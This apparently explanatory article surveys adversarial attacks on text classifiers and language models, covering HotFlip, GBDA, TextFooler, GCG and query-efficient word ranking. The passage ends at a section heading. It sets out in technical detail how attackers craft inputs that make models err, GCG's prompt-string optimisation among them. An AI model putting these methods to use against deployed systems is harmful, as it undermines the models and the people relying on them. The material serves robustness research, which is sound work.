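# Variable-length adversarial attacks on text, and why discrete text is hard to attack

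## What is an adversarial attack on text?

An adversarial attack on text makes a small edit to a passage so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. It is most often a classifier, a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example in which a sentiment classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" keeps the praise but changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence. People build such examples partly to find security holes and partly to learn what a model bases its decisions on, which may help them train a more robust model.

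The formal definition has two halves. Write $f$ for the victim model, $x = x_1 x_2 \dots x_n$ for a text of $n$ words and $y$ for its true label, and suppose the victim starts out right, so that $f(x) = y$. An edited text $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad x' \text{ is close enough to } x \text{ that its true label is still } y.$$

The first half is easy to check by running the model. The second half concerns human readers, and no program can settle it, so attacks use a measurable substitute. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) requires $\mathrm{sim}(x, x') > \ell$, where sim is an automatic similarity score and $\ell$ is a threshold that the attacker picks. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same condition. Both papers present variable-length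 attacks, whose output may be longer or shorter than the input. Most earlier attacks were fixed-length because they swapped words one for one.

In image recognition, the change can be too faint for anyone to see. Text has no equivalent, because two different strings of words are never entirely indistinguishable, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out. The paper's own example comes close. A classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, rates "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but rates it positive when "film" becomes "films". Readers can see the extra letter, but what matters is that they would still call the review negative. A change that keeps the meaning usually keeps the correct label too, but not always. If the task is to sort passages into Modern and Early Modern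 English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Edits, distances and tokens

Three elementary edits are enough to turn any text into any other. Here they are, each applied once to the same short review:

| Edit | Text | Words | Edit distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | The movie is really fantastic | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| substitution | The movie is really amazing | 5 | 1 | 1 |
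| insertion | The whole movie is really fantastic | 6 | 1 | undefined |
| deletion | The movie is fantastic | 4 | 1 | undefined |

None of these is an adversarial example yet. That depends on whether some victim model changes its answer.

The last two columns measure how far each version lies from the original. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts differ, so it compares only texts of equal length. Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, and the lengths can be anything. To compute it, let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of text $a$ and the first $j$ words of text $b$. Then $d(i,0) = i$, $d(0,j) = j$, and otherwise

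$$d(i,j) = \min\{\, d(i-1,j) + 1,\;\; d(i,j-1) + 1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1) + c \,\},$$

where $c$ is 0 if the words $a_i$ and $b_j$ match and 1 if they don't. The three options correspond to a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution.

When two texts have the same length, their edit distance is never larger than their Hamming distance and can be much smaller. For example, "Honestly the movie is fantastic" and "The movie is fantastic honestly" differ at all five positions, ignoring capitals, so their Hamming distance is 5. Their edit distance is only 2, because deleting "honestly" from the front and inserting it at the end turns the first into the second. Guo and colleagues treat the number of steps in their attack as the edit distance between input and output, but it is strictly an upper bound, since a later step can undo an earlier one.

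These counts are in words, but most current models read tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens called word pieces, according to Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. *Utilizing BERT for Information Retrieval* (2024) describes how the vocabulary starts from individual symbols and grows by repeatedly adding the most frequent combinations. Common words therefore get their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. In one of the BERT paper's examples, "birds" is a single token, while "flightless" is split into "flight" and "less", with a mark on "less" to show that it continues a word.

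An attack that replaces "small" with "flightless" keeps the number of words the same but lengthens the sequence of tokens the model receives. Working on tokens can also produce nonsense. Morris and colleagues mention attacks that replaced a word fragment with a complete word and turned "aren't" into "aren'too".

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack uses the target model's parameters, which the attacker can use to compute gradients. These show how the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) would change if the input changed slightly. For text, a gradient is only a rough guide, because the direction it indicates seldom leads to an actual word.

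An attacker without access to the model's parameters can only submit texts and observe the outputs. In a score-based attack, the victim model returns a probability for each label, while in a hard-label attack it returns only the top label. Papers often call both "black-box", but the difference matters a lot in practice. Suppose an edit lowers the victim's confidence in "positive" from 99% to 70%. A score-based attacker sees the drop and knows the edit is worth keeping, whereas a hard-label attacker learns only that the edit didn't change the label. Li and colleagues propose a score-based attack, and Guo and colleagues propose a white-box one.

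### The parts of an attack

TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, describes each of them using the same four components: a goal function, a transformation (the set of allowed edits), constraints, and a search method.

The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. With only two labels, the two goals are the same. Attacks on other tasks can have more unusual goals. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack meant to make an English-to-German translator output a false temperature. The translator handled "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly, but with 102°F in the input, it gave 22°C in the German.

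The transformation generates the edits that the attacker may try. For each position, it supplies a candidate set of words or phrases. It can substitute, insert, delete or reorder, but substitution is the most common. Of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues list in TextAttack, 12 swap whole words and 3 change characters inside words. Only input reduction deletes whole words, and it aims instead to shorten a text as much as possible while the victim's label stays the same.

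Constraints limit which edits an attack can make. Morris and colleagues, in their paper on reevaluating adversarial examples, sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?". Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates a constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" violates one on grammar. A line full of misspellings breaks a limit on character-level difference. "Am I gonna compare thee" might break a constraint against arousing suspicion, because Shakespeare never wrote "gonna". The constraints that apply depend on the attacker's situation. Someone trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone distributing an illegal file to willing customers doesn't much care whether it looks altered.

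Finally, the search method determines the order in which to try edits and which ones to keep. Attacks commonly start by ranking words by importance. They remove or mask each word in turn, measure how much the prediction changes, and then edit the most influential positions first. A greedy search keeps the single best edit at each step, a beam search keeps several partly edited texts, and a genetic algorithm combines texts from a population to produce new ones.

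The goal of TextFooler, the attack behind the "spotless" example, is to cause any wrong label. Its transformation replaces a word with a nearby one in an embedding space, which represents words as points. This space has been adjusted so that synonyms are close together and antonyms are far apart. Its constraints require the same part of speech and a sufficiently high similarity score, and its search greedily replaces words in order of importance.

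When comparing attacks, it matters to keep the parts separate, because an attack can look stronger merely by allowing worse edits. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than that of an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues held the constraints equal, the genetic search succeeded more often, and TextFooler's apparent lead came from looser constraints.

### Masked language models

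Early attacks took their candidate sets from thesauri and embedding spaces, which offer the same candidates for a word whatever sentence it appears in. In 2020 several groups turned to masked language models, which fill a blank in a text using the words on both sides. BERT is the standard one. To train it, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the model predict them. If the chosen token was "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the model received "my dog is" followed by a blank in 80% of cases, a random word instead of "hairy" ("my dog is apple") in 10%, and the original sentence in 10%. This mixture was meant to reduce the mismatch between the training text and the texts the model later has to classify, which contain no blanks. Models in the GPT family predict each word using only the words before it, which is a handicap when the gap is in the middle of a sentence.

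An attacker can use a masked language model to find substitutes for a word. If the attacker blanks out "fantastic" in "The movie is really fantastic", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The attacker can also change the length of the text by inserting a blank between two words or replacing two words with one blank.

A substitute can fit the gap but change the meaning, as in the fluent sentence "The movie is really terrible." Li and colleagues therefore accept a candidate only if the masked language model gives it a high enough probability and the resulting text is similar enough to the original. Roth and colleagues think the approach is worthwhile on the whole, because the substitutes suit their context and the model seldom produces rare words that would look suspicious. But it is slow and needs a lot of memory, and the attacker can't store a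 word's substitutes for reuse, because they change with the surrounding text.

### How papers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Attacked accuracy is the victim's accuracy once the attack has done its work, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Papers report one or the other, and converting between them is easy. Suppose the victim classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly and the attack flips 60 of those 90. Attacked accuracy is 30%, and the success rate is 60/90, or about 67%. In general, if $A$ is the original accuracy and $A'$ the attacked accuracy on the same texts,

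$$\text{success rate} = \frac{A - A'}{A} = 1 - \frac{A'}{A},$$

provided that the attack leaves alone the texts the victim already had wrong.

Guo and colleagues state that their attack lowers accuracy on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, by 96%. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 3.5%, a drop of 86.9 percentage points. The 96% is the success rate, which is the drop divided by the starting accuracy.

The perturbation rate is the share of words or tokens that the attack changed. The unit varies: Guo and colleagues count word pieces, while TextAttack's benchmarks use words. Attacks that can change the text's length also need a rule for counting deletions. Li and colleagues delete by merging two neighbouring tokens into one, and they count one modified token if either of the pair survives ("New York" becomes "York") but two if neither does ("New York" becomes "Seattle").

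Most papers report a similarity score to measure how close the altered text is in meaning to the original. An encoder, typically the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the two texts into vectors $u$ and $v$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, $\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$. Identical texts score 1. The score often differs from human readers' judgments of whether the meaning has survived.

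Perplexity stands in for fluency. A language model reads the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it; for a text of $m$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens, so lower values indicate more predictable text. On Yelp restaurant reviews, Li and colleagues measured a perplexity of 51.5 for the originals and 163.3 for TextFooler's versions. Adding a filter that discarded words unlikely in context reduced perplexity to 90.0, but also reduced the success rate from 77.0% to 34.0%. Fluency and similarity scores are usually averaged over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on difficult inputs may score misleadingly well.

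Researchers usually measure the efficiency of a gradient-free attack by the number of queries it makes, where a query is one text submitted to the victim. Ranking the words of a 100-word review by removing each in turn takes 100 queries before the attacker has edited anything. The number of queries can get large on long texts. Morris and colleagues tested attacks on 1,000 texts from most datasets but on only 100 from IMDB, because some population-based searches needed more than four days for 1,000 of its long reviews.

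## Why can an attacker not follow the gradient as on images?

An image reaches a classifier as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and an attacker can nudge any of them slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this freedom into a very simple attack, the fast gradient sign method. Let $J(x, y)$ be the model's loss on image $x$ with true label $y$. The attacker computes the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry per pixel value, notes whether each entry is positive or negative, and moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

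$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

A linear model shows why such a faint change can matter. Suppose the model computes a score $w \cdot x$ from $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If the attacker shifts each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the score moves by 10.5. If all the weights had size 0.01, random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because its effects mostly cancel out.

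Goodfellow and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, to make the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, and one neural network got 89.4% of the digits wrong. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits easily. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63–69% for the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

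The linear explanation is in some doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether real networks behave linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and found more non-linearity in that direction than in a random one. The method still works, and an attacker who finds the gradient misleading can shrink $\epsilon$, or take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

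### A step that lands between words

A language model also works with numbers, but it looks them up in a table that has one row, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to these embeddings just as well as with respect to pixels, but it is difficult to turn the changed embeddings back into text. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the early attacks on text, against a film-review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 words and 128 coordinates per word. Almost every point in that 128-dimensional space corresponds to no word.

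An invented example in two dimensions shows what goes wrong. A sentiment classifier reads "The movie is really fantastic", and the attacker may change only the last word. The vocabulary offers "fantastic" at $(0, 0)$, "great" at $(0.5, 0)$, "amazing" at $(1, 1.5)$ and "superb" at $(3, 0)$. For a word at $(u, v)$ the classifier computes the score

$$s(u, v) = 2 - 2u + u^2 - v$$

and gives the label "positive" the probability $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Since "positive" is the true label, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$. At "fantastic" the score is 2, the probability is 88%, the loss is 0.127, and the gradient of the loss is $(0.238, 0.119)$.

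A step of length 0.2 along this gradient ends at about $(0.18, 0.09)$, where there is no word. The nearest word is still "fantastic", so rounding to it undoes the step. This happens whenever a step is shorter than half the distance to the closest other word. Longer steps do reach new words. A step of length 1 rounds to "great", one of length 2 to "amazing" and one of length 3 to "superb". Only "amazing" changes the label, while "superb" increases the classifier's confidence that the review is positive. The attacker cannot tell from the gradient which length to choose.

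One baseline in *TextBugger* (2018) takes a gradient sign step and then searches for the nearest word. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) argues that this method treats all tokens as equally vulnerable and replaces every one, which produces incoherent text. Readers see every replaced word, so an attacker has to limit the changes to a few words.

Researchers also perturb embeddings during training to make models more robust, but the perturbed embeddings typically match no word in the dictionary, as *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) recovered some working adversarial texts by building each perturbation from directions that lead to neighbouring words. In one, changing "this" to "that" flipped a review's predicted sentiment from negative to positive.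 Earlier methods without that restriction hardly ever produced usable texts.

Papernot and colleagues skipped the rounding and compared dictionary words directly. At a chosen position, they computed the difference between the current word and each possible substitute, then picked the substitute whose difference best matched the gradient in the signs of its coordinates. Changing about 9 words per review, out of an average of 71, made the classifier misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews. However, the algorithm accepts any word in the dictionary, so a substitution can change the review's meaning. Matching signs also ignores the sizes of the coordinates, which indicate how much each one matters.

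### Estimating the effect of a swap

A better score for a swap comes from the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss. Write $e(\text{old})$ and $e(\text{new})$ for the embeddings of the current word and its substitute, and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

$$L(\text{new}) = L(\text{old}) + \big(e(\text{new}) - e(\text{old})\big) \cdot g + R,$$

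where $R$ collects everything that a straight-line approximation misses. The attacker drops $R$ and uses the dot product as an estimate of how much the swap will raise the loss. Guo and colleagues choose the substitutions in their variable-length attack this way, after a masked language model has cut the vocabulary down to words that suit the context.

Using the gradient to estimate the effect of each substitution is faster than testing it. A text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 3 million single-token substitutions. Testing them all would take 3 million forward passes through the victim model. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient $g$ at all 100 positions, and each estimate then takes one dot product.

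The price is the neglected $R$. If $K$ bounds the curvature of the loss between the two embeddings, then

$$|R| \le \tfrac{1}{2} K \, \lVert e(\text{new}) - e(\text{old}) \rVert^2.$$

On an image, halving the step halves the predicted gain but cuts this bound to a quarter, so a small enough step makes the estimate trustworthy. An attacker on text has no such option, because the distance between two words is a property of the trained model. Here are the three possible swaps for "fantastic" in the two-dimensional example:

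| Substitute | Distance | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | Probability of "positive" after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.50 | +0.119 | +0.125 | 78% |
| amazing | 1.80 | +0.417 | +0.847 | 38% |
| superb | 3.00 | +0.715 | −0.120 | 99% |

The estimate ranks "superb" first, but "superb" is the only swap that lowers the loss. As $u$ increases from 0, the score falls until $u = 1$ and then rises. The gradient at "fantastic" reflects only the initial fall, and "superb" lies well beyond $u = 1$. The estimate is nearly right for "great", which is close to "fantastic". The dot product also favors distant words. If two substitutes lie in the same promising direction, the farther one always gets the higher estimate, even though its estimate is less reliable.

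An attacker can address this with little compute by using the estimates to make a shortlist, running the victim model on each shortlisted swap and keeping the one that raises the loss most. In the example, a shortlist of two words is enough to find "amazing". Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method by Zou and colleagues, uses this approach to optimise a string of tokens attached to a language model's prompt. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a predicted one, which avoids the backward pass. The prediction need not be exact, because the attacker still uses the true loss to choose which swap to accept.

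Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how good GCG's gradient-based shortlist of token substitutions is. They were looking for short prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For 50 such features, they revisited earlier GCG searches and generated 64 new substitutions from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Improvements came almost as often from the bottom of the list as from the top, though the largest ones clustered near the top. They also tried 64 substitutions that the language model considered likely, and many of the ones that helped had poor estimates. The worst-ranked of these helpful substitutions were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

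The gradient is still of some use even though improvements were spread evenly across its top 1,024 tokens, because those tokens had already been selected from the whole vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, more of the better-ranked ones were improvements. So the gradient seems decent at narrowing the vocabulary to a set of candidates, but poor at ranking them. It is uncertain how far this applies to classifiers. Some of the features respond to only a single token, which is hard to find among so many, and a classifier's loss may well be smoother.

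The same experiments give some idea of how much the gradient helps in practice. GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients, on only 56.4% of 486 features. ADAPT starts with a beam search and then alternates between gradient-based swaps and swaps that a language model proposes, and it beat GCG on 70.4% of the features. Gradient methods are still common, though. *TROPT* (2026), a software library for optimising text, includes GCG and several related methods alongside methods that only evaluate the loss.

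### HotFlip

The swap estimate in this form comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who first used it against a news classifier that reads characters. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place of that character and 0 everywhere else. Changing character $a$ to $b$ at position $i$, which they call a flip, subtracts 1 in one place and adds 1 in another, so the estimated change in loss is the difference between two entries of the gradient:

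$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

This equals the dot product above. Looking up an embedding means multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding table, so by the chain rule the entry for $b$ is $e(b) \cdot g$.

To combine several flips, HotFlip runs a beam search and recomputes the gradient after each change. This takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes for beam width $b$ and a budget of $r$ changes. Computing the exact loss of every candidate would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. Sometimes a single flip is enough: changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto's hundredth birthday changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

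HotFlip can also insert and delete characters, by treating each such edit as a series of flips. It stores every word in a row of character slots, with padding (written · here) in the unused slots at the end. Inserting a character pushes the rest of the word one slot to the right, and deleting one pulls the rest to the left:

| Edit | Slots before | Slots after | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| insert "!" in "past" | p a s t · | p a s ! t | 2 |
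| delete "o" from "actor" | a c t o r | a c t r · | 2 |
| delete "l" from "lowered" | l o w e r e d | o w e r e d · | 7 |

The estimate for an edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips. A long series would tend to get a large total just by being long, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the total by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the vector that describes $N$ flips. Deleting the first letter of "lowered" takes seven flips, so they divide its total by 3.7, whereas they divide the estimate for a single flip by 1.4.

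Treating an insertion or deletion as a series of flips allows length changes without a new method, but it makes the estimate less reliable. Each flip adds its own approximation error, and summing the flips ignores how they interact. For example, the estimate for the one missing letter in "owered" is a sum over seven separate replacements. Insertions and deletions also take longer to generate, by a factor equal to the number of slots per word. In the experiments, about 80% of the edits HotFlip chose were flips, and most of the rest were deletions.

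By changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the character-based classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. The edits affected people much less. Crowd workers who sorted the articles had a median accuracy of 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions.

Word-level attacks turned out to be much harder. For a classifier of film-review sentences, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each substitute to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. The word-level attack also only substitutes words and does not insert or delete them. Deleting a character shifts only the characters after it in the same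 word, but deleting the first word of a 200-word review would shift all the others. The estimate would then add up some 200 swaps, most of them between unrelated words.

### Optimising probabilities instead of words

Another way around discreteness is to make the text continuous for as long as the optimisation runs. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, did this with a method they call GBDA. (Its first author is Chuan Guo, while Junliang Guo led the work on the variable-length attack.) For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, GBDA keeps a matrix $\Theta$ with $n$ rows and $V$ columns. A softmax function turns row $i$ into a list of probabilities $\pi_i$ for the token at position $i$, and the victim receives the corresponding average of embeddings,

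$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_{ij} \, e(j).$$

These averages vary smoothly with $\Theta$, so an attacker can use ordinary gradient descent. The matrix initially strongly favours the original text. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the paper's two starting values give each original token a probability of about 84% or 99%.

An average of words is still not a word, and the optimiser can exploit that. In the two-dimensional example, a blend of two-thirds "fantastic" and one-third "superb" sits at $(1, 0)$, where the loss is 0.313. That is higher than the loss at "fantastic" (0.127) or at "superb" (0.007), so the blend looks like progress although neither word is any use. To counter this, GBDA adds random noise to each row before the softmax and divides by a temperature $T$:

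$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + \gamma_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + \gamma_{iv})/T\big)}.$$

The $\gamma_{ij}$ are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, hence the name Gumbel-softmax. At a low temperature, each sample puts nearly all its weight on one token, and that token is $j$ with a probability close to $\pi_{ij}$. The optimiser uses the average result over many samples, so a blend of tokens scores badly if it works only as a blend. The attack's objective also penalises disfluent text and drift from the original meaning.

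After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attacker draws texts from the matrix and tests them on the victim until one succeeds, up to a limit of 100 attempts. The same matrix can also be used to attack a different model. In a second experiment, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues optimised it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and submitted up to 1,000 of the resulting texts to a BERT classifier. They needed only the classifier's predicted label. BERT-Attack, the comparison in the last column, is a score-based attack that gets its substitutes from a masked language model.

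| Dataset | BERT's original accuracy | After GBDA with BERT's gradients | After GBDA transferred from GPT-2 | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% (107 queries) | 10.6% (213 queries) |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% (43 queries) | 5.1% (273 queries) |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% (116 queries) | 11.4% (454 queries) |

These were strong results in 2021, and they showed that gradients could be useful for attacking text. The query counts make the transferred attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, since they leave out the optimisation on GPT-2. Some of the successes are also doubtful as adversarial examples. In a news item about the European Union's accession talks with Turkey, GBDA replaced the country "Turkey" with the city "Barcelona". In an example where the classifier has to compare two statements, GBDA changed "There is no assigned value" to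 "There is varying assigned value", which arguably also changes the correct answer.

The relaxation is best treated as an approximation near one text. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a similar relaxation to work out how much a small paraphrase can affect a classifier, but they do not claim that paraphrases in general form a smooth surface. Their continuous theory matches a search over real paraphrases when the candidates cover the neighbourhood of the original text closely enough.

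GBDA also fixes the output length before the optimisation starts. Each of the $n$ rows produces exactly one token, so every text drawn from the matrix has $n$ tokens. An insertion would need an extra row, and the gradient with respect to $\Theta$ covers only the existing rows. To imitate a deletion, every row from the deleted token onwards would have to take over the contents of the next one, and the last row would still have to produce a token. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues acknowledge that allowing only substitutions is a clear limitation. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applies the same relaxation to fragments of words, but it splits the words first and then substitutes fragments one for one. Neither method has a token that can occupy a position without counting as text. The variable-length attack gets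 one by training the victim model to ignore a special blank token.

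## Why is text still hard to attack without gradients?

An attacker without gradients never has to round a step to the nearest word, because every query is already a real text. The victim model's output also shows the exact effect of a swap, which a gradient only estimates. But each output applies only to the text queried, whereas gradient-free attacks on images work because the attacker can use one output to learn something about many other images.

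Finite differences are the simplest of these methods. To estimate how the loss $L$ changes with pixel $i$, the attacker brightens the pixel by a small amount $h$, darkens it by the same amount, and computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h u_i) - L(x - h u_i)}{2h},$$

where $u_i$ has a 1 for that pixel and 0 everywhere else. The error shrinks roughly with $h^2$. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so the full gradient takes 1,568 queries, and it then predicts the effect of any sufficiently small change to the image.

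Text doesn't allow a small step $h$, because the smallest change swaps a whole word. An attacker who tries one substitute learns little about the other substitutes for that word. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "great" and "superb" lie in the same direction from "fantastic", but switching to "great" raises the loss and switching to "superb" lowers it.

When the victim model returns only labels, an attacker on images can instead follow the boundary between two labels. The attacker takes any image $z$ that the model gets wrong and blends it with the original $x$. Every blend $(1-t)x + tz$ is also an image, so the attacker can find a point where the label changes by repeatedly halving the interval between $x$ and $z$. Ten queries locate this point to within a thousandth of the distance between them. The attacker then moves along the boundary in small steps towards $x$.

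An attacker can't blend two texts to get a midpoint between them. If the texts differ in ten words, the attacker can turn one into the other a word at a time, but there are about 3.6 million possible orders. If the two have different labels, a binary search along one of these orders still finds a text where the label changes. Another order may lead to a very different text, and no small steps connect the two.

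### How many texts there are

If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible substitutes, every position has $T+1$ options. The number of altered texts is therefore $(T+1)^W - 1$, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out. For a 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word, this is

$$51^{20} - 1 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{34}.$$

If each word in a 20-word text has 50 possible substitutes, an attacker can form about $10^{34}$ texts. Testing them all at a million queries a second would take more than $10^{20}$ years. Even if the attacker may change at most three words, about 143 million texts remain.

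A greedy attack tests only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of substitutes. It can rank the 20 words with 20 queries and then try 50 substitutes for each word in turn, which adds at most 1,000 queries. A more careful greedy search reconsiders every unchanged word before each swap, so it needs up to $50 \times (20 + 19 + \dots + 1) = 10{,}500$ queries. The gap widens with length. For a 100-word review, the two searches need up to 5,100 and 252,500 queries, respectively.

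### Ranking words and replacing them in order

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, is the standard example of the cheaper approach. It begins by deleting each word in turn. If $F_y(x)$ is the probability that the victim gives the true label $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the importance of word $i$ is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

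TextFooler scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the probability of the original label. If the deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability. Suppose a classifier is 99% sure that "The movie is really fantastic" is positive. If deleting "really" lowers this to 97%, the word scores 0.02. If deleting "fantastic" changes the probabilities to 30% positive and 70% negative, it scores $0.69 + 0.69 = 1.38$.

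TextFooler skips very common words such as "the" and "when", then works down the ranking:

1. It takes the 50 nearest synonyms, keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and applies its constraints on part of speech and sentence similarity.
2. It queries the victim with each remaining candidate in place.
3. If any candidates change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the victim's confidence most, if any does, and goes on to the next word.

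The filters and the early stop let the attack use far fewer queries than the worst case. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues counted an average of 166 queries for film-review sentences of about 20 words, 1,134 for IMDB reviews of about 215 words, and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words.

BERT-Attack follows the same two stages, but it ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, according to Roth and colleagues, and uses a masked language model to generate substitutes. Masking keeps the sentence's structure intact, so the score should depend less on grammatical damage from a missing word. But masks rarely appear in a classifier's ordinary input, so they may affect its output in odd ways.

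Either way, the ranking is only a rough guide. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *SEP-Attack* that deleting a word alters the context of all the others, and that the text keeps changing as the attack replaces words. Their method allows for a bad ranking by replacing more words than the final limit permits and then restoring the ones that matter least. It does this on surrogate models, which are other classifiers that the attacker controls, and submits only the most promising texts to the victim. This reduces the number of queries to the victim, but it works only if the victim makes the same mistakes as the surrogates. The method swaps synonyms one for one, so the length stays fixed.

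On long texts, ranking the words can also take a large share of the queries. An attacker who only needs the most important word can delete each half of the text in turn, continue with the half whose absence matters more, and repeat. In a 200-word text this takes about 16 queries instead of 200, but finding each further word takes more queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) tested this halving method on IMDB reviews against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It averaged 484 queries per successful attack, compared with 425 for testing every word.

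Hybrid Select divides the text into a few parts and narrows the search until a part is shorter than a tenth of the text, then tests the remaining words one by one. The best variant, which first divides the text into sentences, needed 362 queries, and its success rate was 98% instead of 99%. Dynamic Select chooses the number of parts from the text's length, using settings learned on other texts. On its own, it averaged 456 queries, more than testing every word.

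The paper reports savings of up to about 26%, using the drop from 484 to 362 queries as its example. Compared with testing every word, the saving is 15%. Against Llama 3, a larger language model from Meta, the same variant needed slightly more queries than testing every word (454 against 430). It also tended to change more words (9% instead of 7% in the DistilBERT experiment). These score-based attacks delete passages only to find important words, and the only changes they make in the final text are synonym substitutions.

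### Searching with a population of texts

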